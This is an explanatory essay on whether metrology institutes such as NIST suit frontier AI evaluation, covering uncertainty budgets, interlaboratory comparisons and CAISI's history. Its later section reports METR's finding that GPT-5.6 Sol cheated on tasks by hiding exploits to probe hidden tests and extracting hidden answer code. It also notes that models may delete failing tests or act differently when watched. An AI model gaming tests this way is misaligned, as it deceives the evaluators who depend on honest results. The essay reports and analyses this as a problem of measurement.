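# Whether metrology institutes are suited to leading frontier AI evaluation

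## What does a metrology institute do, and what would leading AI evaluation involve?

A metrology institute is a national body that maintains measurement standards and gives other laboratories a common reference. Examples include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the United Kingdom. Most of their work concerns physical quantities such as mass, time and voltage, and the chemical composition of materials. Since 2023 NIST has also housed the US government's main civilian unit for testing frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. That unit, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models from the leading AI companies, often before their public release.

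Whether a metrology institute should lead this testing depends a good deal on what "leading" covers and on how closely testing a language model resembles the work the institute already does.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

A shopper buys a piece of cheese, the scale reads 500 g, and she pays for 500 g. She can't check the number herself, so she relies on a series of comparisons that ends at a national laboratory. The terms for the parts of this series come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which eight international organizations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The corrected printing of the third edition is JCGM (2012). A draft of the fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to national standards bodies for a vote between April and July 2026.

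Before measuring anything, people have to define the measurand, which JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand* describes as the "quantity intended to be measured". "The weight of the cheese" is not quite specific enough, because it could include or exclude the wrapper, and it could mean the weight at the moment of sale or when the dairy cut the piece and it still held more water. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. If the room is at 23 °C, the laboratory has measured a slightly different length and must correct for it.

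Next, a technician has to calibrate the scale, which means connecting the number on the display to known masses. JCGM splits calibration into two steps. First, the technician puts weights of known mass on the scale and records the readings, along with the uncertainties in both the masses and the readings. She then uses that record to turn later readings into measured values. If a 500 g weight produces a reading of 501 g, a later reading of 501 g means 500 g of cheese.

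She knows that the weight she uses is 500 g because somebody calibrated it against a more accurate one. In the United States, this typically happens at a state laboratory, which sends its own best weights to NIST. NIST's masses, in turn, trace back to the definition of the kilogram. For more than a century, the kilogram was defined by a single metal cylinder in France, which its keepers used only once every 50 years, as Possolo, Bruce and Watters note in *Metrological Traceability*, a technical note on NIST's policy. Under a new definition that governments approved in 2018, a laboratory can realize the kilogram itself with an instrument called a Kibble balance.

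The shopper's 500 g is traceable if someone can relate it to that reference through "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty" (JCGM, *2.41 metrological traceability*). Possolo and colleagues insist that only results are traceable, never instruments, laboratories or organizations, so a shop's results aren't traceable just because it owns a weight that NIST once calibrated. JCGM notes that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

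Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given everything known to affect the result. The formal definition, in JCGM's entry *2.26 measurement uncertainty*, is a non-negative parameter for the dispersion of those values. Some invented figures show how it adds up. Suppose the technician's weight carries a standard uncertainty of 0.05 g. Repeated weighings of the same piece scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 g. The display rounds to the nearest gram, which contributes 1/√12, or about 0.29 g. Independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

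u = √(0.05² + 0.5² + 0.29²) ≈ 0.58 g

Doubling that figure gives the usual 95% interval, so the cheese weighs 500 g ± 1.2 g. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the shop's scale rather than the weight at the end of the chain.

If the wrapper weighs 3 g and nobody has said whether it counts, two careful shops can disagree by 3 g, well outside their stated intervals, without either making an error. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, and a better scale cannot reduce it because it comes from an incomplete definition of the measurand.

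Weights are enough for measuring mass, but a laboratory that tests the same cheese for lead needs a reference material. Possolo and colleagues, following an international guide, define this as a material that is homogeneous and stable enough in a specified property for its intended use in measurement. NIST sells a lead solution for this, with a certificate giving the mass fraction of lead and its uncertainty. The laboratory runs its usual method on the solution, and if the result differs from the certified value by more than the uncertainties allow, it has reason to suspect its method. The certificate expires because NIST vouches for the value only while it has grounds to think the material is stable.

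NIST's other measurement services include test methods, reference data, laboratory accreditation, and materials that laboratories can use to test their own competence. NIST strictly limits what others may use its name to imply. A calibration result applies only to the device calibrated, at the time of calibration, and NIST does not endorse products.

### The steps of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Cybersecurity makes a convenient example, since CAISI lists the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of attacks among the skills it evaluates. An invented but fairly typical test would go like this:

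1. The evaluator chooses a capability or a risk, here the ability to break into computer systems without human help.
2. She chooses tasks to stand for it, say 100 small programs, each with one planted flaw and a hidden password that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw.
3. She sets up the model: the instructions it receives, the software tools it may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget. The general term for this support is elicitation, and a model with poor support may fail at tasks it could otherwise do. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as CAISI said in May 2026, because a model that refuses a task reveals little about whether it could have done it.
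4. She runs the model on the tasks, usually several times each, since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
5. She scores the results. Here a short script can check for the password. Where the output is an essay or a laboratory plan, a human expert or a second AI model has to grade it.
6. She interprets the score, by comparing it with what human experts or earlier models achieve and by judging whether success on the tasks predicts anything outside the test.

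Suppose the model finds 60 of the 100 passwords. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard uncertainty of the success rate p over n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 0.05. The 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, says that some published benchmark results lack even this simple calculation.

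They are more worried about the early steps. Many evaluations, they write, do not state precisely what the evaluator measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. A developer may claim that a model is capable of "mathematical reasoning" when the test measured only its accuracy on a set of math problems. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. The cheese wrapper poses a somewhat similar problem, but the gap left by a missing definition in AI evaluation is usually much larger than 3 g in 500.

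Metrologists have faced a version of this problem in counting. Possolo and colleagues discuss a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 cells. They consider it trivial to call the 63 traceable to the number one. The more important standard defines what qualifies as a neutrophil, and the International System of Units does not supply it. For blood cells, they suggest a varied collection of images and a list of identifying features. An evaluator who reports 60 successful break-ins needs an equivalent standard for what counts as a break-in. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary moves toward covering such cases, with a new chapter on properties that sort things into classes without ranking them. Whether a model complied with a request or refused it would be one such property.

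### Five things that "leading" could mean

Leading AI evaluation involves several jobs, and an institute could be good at one and unfit for another. The table lists five of these jobs, each beside its nearest counterpart in work on weights and scales.

| Function | Weights and scales | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting methods | Written procedures for testing a scale and stating the uncertainty | Procedures for choosing tasks, setting up models and reporting scores |
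| Keeping reference tasks | Mass standards and certified reference materials | Test sets with known properties, including some that developers never see |
| Comparing evaluators | Several laboratories measure the same weight and check that they agree | Several evaluators test the same model and check that they agree |
| Testing new models | Calibration or special testing of a customer's device | Tests of a model before its release or soon after |
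| Deciding on a release | An inspector bars a faulty scale from trade | An authority blocks, delays or limits a model because of a result |

Metrology institutes ordinarily do the first three, and NIST already works on methods for AI. It runs the Metrology Center, an online catalogue of metrics and measurement methods for AI systems. Anyone may submit an entry, and NIST states that inclusion is not an endorsement. NIST also convenes an industry consortium, in which one group writes early drafts of testing standards for private standards bodies to take up, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

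Reference tasks would be the AI counterpart of the lead solution. They would also have to stay stable, but a set of questions stops being a fair test once developers have trained a model on the answers. This has led to interest in sequestered tests, whose keeper withholds the questions and data from developers. Metrology also has an established method for comparing evaluators, the interlaboratory comparison, in which laboratories measure the same item and check whether their results agree within their stated uncertainties.

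Testing new models fits the tradition less well. Metrology institutes do test individual devices for customers, and NIST offers "special tests" for rare or unique requests and for services whose methods it is still perfecting. A pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release, could count as a special test of the second kind. But a voltmeter test normally starts with an agreed quantity to measure, whereas the evaluator of a new model has to work out what to look for. The developer who supplies the model also has a commercial interest in the result. CAISI does this work anyway, under voluntary agreements, and by May 2026 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

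Deciding whether an AI model can be released would fall outside a metrology institute's ordinary role. In most countries, the inspectors with legal powers to check shop scales do not work for the metrology institute. *World Metrology Day* (2026), a press release from the field's two international bodies, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes national legal metrology authorities, which enforce the rules on measurement, as having a role distinct from that of the institutes. A few countries combine the two roles in one body, but the United States does not. *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) describes NIST, the US institute, as a "nonregulatory agency".

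CAISI has inherited that position. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, observed that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had only a peripheral role in the decision. So for NIST to "lead" in this last sense, Congress or the president would have to give it a kind of authority it has never held over scales.

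### How the work came to NIST

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. Bloomberg Government traces NIST's AI work on speech recognition to the 1990s and notes its long-running studies of bias in facial recognition. These research programs studied particular technologies, and nobody expected NIST to examine a company's unreleased flagship product.

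That changed in 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI and gave NIST a central part in carrying it out. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute, which began working with OpenAI and Anthropic. A consortium of companies, universities and other organizations launched in 2024 with about 200 partners, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

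Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. The Trump administration nonetheless kept the testing unit and in June 2025 renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, described the change as a pivot away from "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the center the government's main point of contact for industry on frontier AI testing and research.

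The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, charged NIST with leading "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". Read literally, those words cover setting methods and perhaps maintaining reference tasks. CAISI's own assignments under the plan go further. It counts seventeen, on subjects including national security evaluations, AI security research, analysis of foreign competition and voluntary standards. Its summary of them mentions no power over releases.

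The center's most recent change of name followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to write a federal definition of the term (Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November it was still part of the Commerce Department, though its officials had begun to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

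Supporters of a metrology institute argue that it is neutral, widely trusted, and experienced in stating what it measured and how uncertain the result is, which they consider the weakest part of AI evaluation. Skeptics respond that its procedures are too slow for models that change within months, that it cannot easily hire machine learning experts, and that it can examine only what developers agree to show it. They also argue that an AI capability may not be a stable enough quantity for its methods to work.

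## What can measurement science add to AI evaluation?

CAISI criticizes AI evaluations for being vague about what they measure and for leaving out error bars. Keller and colleagues add that many reports on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method, ignore uncertainty when comparing models. They also list as an open question how evaluators should identify and quantify the sources of uncertainty.

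Practice outside government doesn't look much better. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks used any statistical test. The article also reports that when developers do draw error bars, the bars nearly always show one standard error. Such a bar covers the true value about two-thirds of the time, but many readers will assume it does so 95% of the time.

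### An uncertainty budget for a benchmark

*Reality Check* (2025) says that metrology provides the foundations for estimating uncertainty from several sources of random and systematic error. The usual tool is the uncertainty budget. A technician lists every influence on the result she can think of, estimates how far each could shift it, expresses each estimate as a standard deviation, and combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The calculation for the 500 g of cheese was an uncertainty budget with three lines.

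She can fill in some lines by repeating the measurement and looking at the scatter. For others, she has to rely on a certificate, an earlier experiment or her own judgment. If she knows only that an effect lies within ±a, she can treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3.

Many influences can affect a language model's evaluation results, and NIST has begun to list them. In January 2026 it released NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* identifies the main audience as technical staff at AI developers, organizations that deploy AI, and independent testers. The draft covers three stages: choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

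Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, then built on the draft through a joint network of AI institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers many of the settings that can move a score:

- Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Answers vary somewhat even at a temperature of zero, because of the way providers process requests in batches.
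- Reasoning effort, meaning how much working the model does before it answers, and the number of attempts it gets.
- The company that runs the model. Two providers may offer the same model with different numerical precision or different limits on the length of the input.
- Whether the model's safeguards are on or off.
- The choice of grader, and the rule for turning several attempts into one score.

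Suppose a model averages 70% on a benchmark of 200 questions, with five runs on each question. A budget for that result could look like this:

| Influence | How the evaluator estimates it | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Spread of accuracy from question to question | 2.4 |
| Variation between runs | Scatter of the five runs on each question | 0.9 |
| Wording of the prompt | Spread of scores under several reasonable prompts | 3.0 |
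| Mistakes by the grader | Check against human grades, limits of ±2 points | 1.2 |
| Provider's settings | Trial with a second provider, limits of ±1 point | 0.6 |
| Combined | Root of the sum of squares | 4.2 |

Doubling the combined uncertainty gives a result of 70% ± 8 points. An evaluator who wants a tighter result can use the uncertainty estimates to decide where to spend money. Averaging over four prompts would lower the combined uncertainty to 3.3 points, while doubling the number of questions would lower it only to 3.8 and work on the provider's settings would barely change it.

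Most of these figures are invented, but the one for prompts comes from real data. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by members of the network in which one model solved 67.5% of a set of hacking tasks with the standard prompt, and 62.0% and 62.8% with two other prompts. The standard deviation of those three scores is 3.0 points. This estimate is shaky, and the effect of the prompt was not significant when the testers fitted one statistical model to all their runs.

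Whether prompt wording belongs in the uncertainty budget depends on the measurand, the quantity being measured. If the evaluator wants the model's accuracy with one particular prompt, the wording contributes no uncertainty. If she wants the best the model can do, a prompt that lowers the score is poor elicitation, and she should discard it instead of averaging it in. She has to decide which of these she is measuring to draw up the budget.

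Repeating a test won't reveal some influences on the result, because they can affect every run in the same way. A model may find the answers online, or delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. It may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being evaluated. The network advises reading transcripts of the runs, with help from automated scanners when there are too many to read.

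### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

A second NIST publication covers the first two lines of the budget. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two things that "70% accuracy" can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the specific questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions that the benchmark represents. The best estimate may be 70% for both, but the uncertainties differ.

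Each question has its own probability of a right answer. The model may get one question right every time and another in two runs out of five. The between-question variance measures how much these probabilities differ across the benchmark. The within-question variance measures how much results vary between runs of the same question, averaged over all questions. In the example, if the between-question variance is 0.12, the within-question variance is 0.09, because the two add up to 0.21, the variance of any right-or-wrong result with a mean of 70% (0.7 × 0.3).

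If the evaluator cares only about these 200 questions, she has no sampling of questions to worry about. All that remains is the scatter between runs, averaged over 1,000 answers:

u = √(within / (questions × runs)) = √(0.09 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 points

For the wider population she has to allow for the luck of having these questions and not others. She has only 200 questions, however many times she runs each one:

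u = √(between / questions + within / (questions × runs)) = √(0.12 / 200 + 0.09 / 1,000) ≈ 2.6 points

A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 answers as independent:

u = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / answers) = √(0.21 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 points

That figure is too large for the fixed set and too small, by nearly half, for the wider population.

Suppose a rival model scores 73.5% under the same conditions, with the same variances. On these 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the lead of 3.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the wider population of questions, the standard error could be as high as 3.7 points, and the lead might disappear on a fresh set. This standard error would be lower if both models tend to get the same questions wrong, because the choice of questions would then affect both scores equally. NIST found in real data that some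 pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Repeating the runs can't make up for having too few tasks. With unlimited runs, the standard error would fall only from 2.6 points to 2.4. With the same variances but 40 tasks instead of 200, it would rise from 2.6 points to 5.9, giving an interval of about ±12, and 40 is a realistic number for difficult hacking tests. The formula also shows how much precision evaluators lose by following one of the network's recommendations, which is to tune their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and report results only on the rest. This guards against a score that is high because the evaluator fitted the prompt to the questions she reports. But if it leaves her with 50 of the 200 questions, her standard error for the wider population doubles to 5.3 points. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb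 that matters less for large question sets.

NIST AI 800-3 also proposes a different way to analyze the answers, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability p that a language model answers a question correctly follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + q

where a is the ability of the language model and q is the easiness of the question. The method treats the values of q as draws from a bell curve centered on zero. A language model with a = 1 answers a typical question correctly 73% of the time, and a hard one with q = −2 only 27% of the time. The analyst fits all the values at once and gets an estimate of each model's ability and each question's difficulty, as well as the accuracy.

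Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models' answers to three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the results, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times and using formulas like the ones above narrowed the intervals for both kinds of accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the mixed model narrowed them further and gave similar estimates of the accuracy itself.

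To achieve this gain, the mixed model relies on more assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution. Analysts can check some of these against the data, but they can't easily check whether the questions represent a wider population, because benchmark writers seldom draw questions at random from a defined pool.

The analysis also produced findings that may be as useful as the narrower intervals. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were unusually hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions proved. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. But results on the table test varied less between runs of the same question, and more between questions, than results on the logic test. To get a more precise estimate, an evaluator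 should therefore add questions to the table test before adding runs, while the case for extra runs is stronger for the logic test.

All of this concerns short questions with checkable answers. The network's document is similarly narrow, leaving out tests of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks), tests of safeguards, and human uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. These cover much of what governments want to know about frontier models. NIST AI 800-2 does address agents, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

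### When two laboratories test the same model

A budget contains only the influences that its author thought of. To find the others, metrologists run an interlaboratory comparison. Each laboratory, without knowing the others' results, reports a value x with an expanded uncertainty U, the half-width of its 95% interval. For any two of them, the usual yardstick is the E_n score:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

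If the size of E_n is above 1, the laboratories disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Suppose one AI evaluator reports that a model solves 62 ± 3% of a set of tasks and another reports 70 ± 4% for the same model and tasks. E_n is then 8 / √(9 + 16) = 8/5 = 1.6, so at least one evaluator has overlooked a source of error.

Two evaluators' results could differ for many reasons. The second evaluator may have allowed the model a larger computing budget. The first may have left the safeguards on and counted refusals as failures, or used a provider that runs the model at lower numerical precision. Each evaluator's interval could be correct for its own setup. To find the cause, they would change one setting at a time until the results agreed.

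Evaluators can lower this score simply by claiming larger uncertainties. If both evaluators had claimed ±8, E_n would have been 0.7 and nobody would have looked for a cause. The comparison works only if someone also checks that the stated uncertainties are reasonable.

The nearest case in frontier AI is a series of joint tests by the international network. In the first, a pilot in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes weekly meetings of technical experts, who recorded their choices of temperature, prompts and answer length to see how these affected the results. The members knew, as NIST noted, that some benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models, but they mainly wanted to learn how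 to run a joint test.

The third exercise examined the settings in more detail. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Each body then varied different settings and held the rest constant. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the testers used CAISI's implementation of Cybench.

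Experiments like these supply the numbers for an uncertainty budget. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures significantly lowered one model's success rate but did not change the other's. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five. One model had reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate because it was mostly wasting the tokens.

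The bodies divided the variations among themselves, so the exercise did little to test whether two of them would independently get the same score. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea came closer to such a test in June 2026. They gave three models the same 12 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting with another company without revealing plans to sue it. The institutes shared the scoring criteria and used the same language model as judge, but each built its own software to run the tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts from both sides. The table shows the share of runs in which the model did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

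| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 0.1 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 1.3 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 0.2 |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 0.1 |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 0.3 |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the counts, assuming each institute's expanded uncertainty is twice √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of runs, between 52 and 60. Because both institutes used the same tasks, the formula for a fixed set, which gives a smaller uncertainty, would be fairer and would raise all six scores. Even so, five of the six results agree to within five points, which is better than one might expect from two independently built systems, while the institutes clearly disagree on the sixth.

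On the tasks that Singapore designed, the 23-point gap in Model B's results lies in whether it completed the task correctly, not in whether it leaked data. Its runs were fully safe 100% of the time in Singapore and 98.3% in Korea. Several differences in setup might explain the gap. Singapore's model talked to a simulated user directly, while Korea's had to call a tool to ask a question. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps, and Korea after 150 messages. Some of the office software was imitation in Singapore and live in Korea. The two institutes kept such differences on purpose, to see the same problem under different conditions, and concluded that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems. In a metrological comparison, the next step would be to swap these settings between the two setups one at a time.

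A smaller discrepancy came from a choice about what to count, as with the cheese wrapper, and not from either institute's software. Singapore excluded runs that hit its limit, including 17 on the Korean tasks, where none of Korea's runs did. If Singapore had counted its excluded runs as failures, Model B's 36.4% would have been 33.3%.

### Does this take a metrology institute?

None of the mathematics so far is specific to metrology. Psychometricians, who design and analyze tests of human abilities, have long separated the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. NIST itself describes mixed models as established in other fields but rarely used in AI evaluation. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement splits the noise in an evaluation into randomness in the model's answers, sensitivity to prompts, disagreement between graders, and the choice of questions.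 This breakdown is roughly the same as the uncertainty budget above, and the textbook's tools come from psychometrics.

Government evaluators without a metrology background also use these methods. The UK AI Security Institute, which is separate from the country's metrology institute, NPL, developed software called HiBayES for fitting models of the same family. The third joint exercise relied on it, and the report on that exercise first appeared in 2025, months before NIST AI 800-3. Singapore and Korea also ran the comparison with the clearest result without needing their metrology institutes. The ability of NIST's staff to calculate a standard error is therefore a weak argument for choosing NIST, because a government could hire a few good statisticians instead.

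The better argument is that metrology institutes can get other people to use their methods. NIST published its AI 800-2 draft at the end of January 2026, and by July ten governments and blocs had endorsed a document that builds on it. Outside researchers also brought their work to NIST. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) came from a group that studies the reliability of AI agents and wanted the draft to reflect its findings. A university can write an equally good guide but would probably have more trouble persuading ten governments to adopt it.

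Metrology institutes also have a link to accreditation that universities and AI institutes lack. In accreditation, an outside assessor checks a laboratory's written methods, the competence of its staff and the reasoning behind its stated uncertainties. This check addresses the weakness of the E_n score, since an accredited laboratory cannot simply widen its intervals until it agrees with everyone. If accreditation covered AI evaluators, a government that received a score from a private company would not have to examine the company's methods itself.

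Measurement science can also contribute reference materials. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program that gives developers test data their models have not seen, with common metrics and scoring. It is the closest NIST has come to an AI counterpart of the lead solution. Defense One (2026) reported that the program would begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These subjects suit a measurement program, but they differ from the hacking and bioweapons questions that dominate frontier testing.

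Finally, metrology institutes have to act on the results of their comparisons. Under an international arrangement from 1999, national metrology institutes accept one another's calibration certificates, and an institute that wants others to recognize its claims has to back them with comparison results. If a result is bad, the institute must find the error or reduce its claims. AI institutes have no equivalent arrangement. When Singapore measured 58% and Korea 35%, neither had to withdraw its figure or explain the gap.

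## Is there a stable quantity to measure?

Asking Singapore and South Korea to explain their 23-point gap makes sense only because their institutes set out to measure roughly the same thing. Governments also want to know vaguer things, such as whether a model is dangerous or trustworthy. Skeptics argue that neither danger nor trustworthiness is a quantity, so an institute built to measure quantities can do little to answer these questions.

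According to the entry *2.1 measurement* in JCGM's vocabulary of metrology, measuring a quantity presupposes describing it in a way that suits the intended use of the result. Without such a description, a laboratory can still produce numbers, but nobody can tell whether two of them conflict.

Metrologists also encounter loosely described quantities. According to *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, metrology institutes that compare results first try to agree on a definition of the quantity. Each institute then corrects for any difference between that definition and what its instrument responds to.

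For AI, the objection combines four problems. People disagree about what the concept being measured means. The score depends on elicitation, the support an evaluator gives the model. The model and the test both change over time. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Disagreement about the concept

A government might ask whether a model has a "dangerous cyber capability". An evaluator could test whether the model can break into a company's network on its own, whether it makes a skilled attacker faster, or whether it lets a beginner do something they couldn't do before. The same model could do well on one test and badly on another. The right test depends on which attackers the government worries about, and careful testing can't determine which attackers those should be.

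Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a framework from the social sciences for such cases. It separates the background concept (everything people might mean by a term) from the systematized concept (an explicit definition tied to observable things). The measurement instruments and the measurements form the next two levels.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first picks the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She then draws on research in psychology and linguistics to list patterns that demean them, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Her measure is the number of times these patterns occur in a model's output. She builds the instrument only after these steps, by choosing annotators (linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers), writing guidelines for them and running a pilot.

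People can dispute every one of these choices, for example by pointing out that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, but they are at least arguing over a written definition. Machine learning researchers usually skip that definition and go straight from the background concept to the instrument, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues observed in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024). Readers then have to work out what the benchmark measures from its questions and grading rules.

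A contested concept can therefore become measurable once someone fixes a definition, though others may not accept that definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its thinking with a human's, so they could reasonably want different tests.

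### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, ran into a clear case of a missing definition. Its best-known measure, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified notation, the curve is

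log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right side is zero and p is 50%. With a horizon of 2 hours and b = 0.7, the model would succeed on about 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, and a model usually finishes a task much faster than a person would.

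When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three rules:

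| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A hypothetical example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solving 40 honestly, failing 20 and cheating on 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those attempts (40 out of 60), and 80% if cheating counts as success. With b = 0.7, the formula gives time horizons of about 5, 16 and 32 hours. If the evaluator ran 10,000 attempts with the same proportions, the three estimates would be the same, with narrower intervals.

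This is definitional uncertainty, like the wrapper on the cheese. JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given measurand, and adds that this minimum changes with the detail in the definition. Without a rule for how to treat cheating, any figure from 11 hours to over 270 hours could be a correct answer for "the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol".

The factor of 24 is imprecise. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, and only five of its 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder reported. The interval around the 71-hour estimate is huge because dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. More long tasks would help with both problems, but METR would still have to decide how to count an attempt in which the model cheated.

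METR states its rule for scoring cheating, which removes much of the definitional uncertainty, but the best rule depends on the purpose. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking has some reason to count it as success, because exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skills as exploiting one elsewhere. Neither rule shows what the model could have done without cheating.

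METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a sensible use of expert judgment, but it was not a measurement, and a metrology institute would probably find it harder to endorse.

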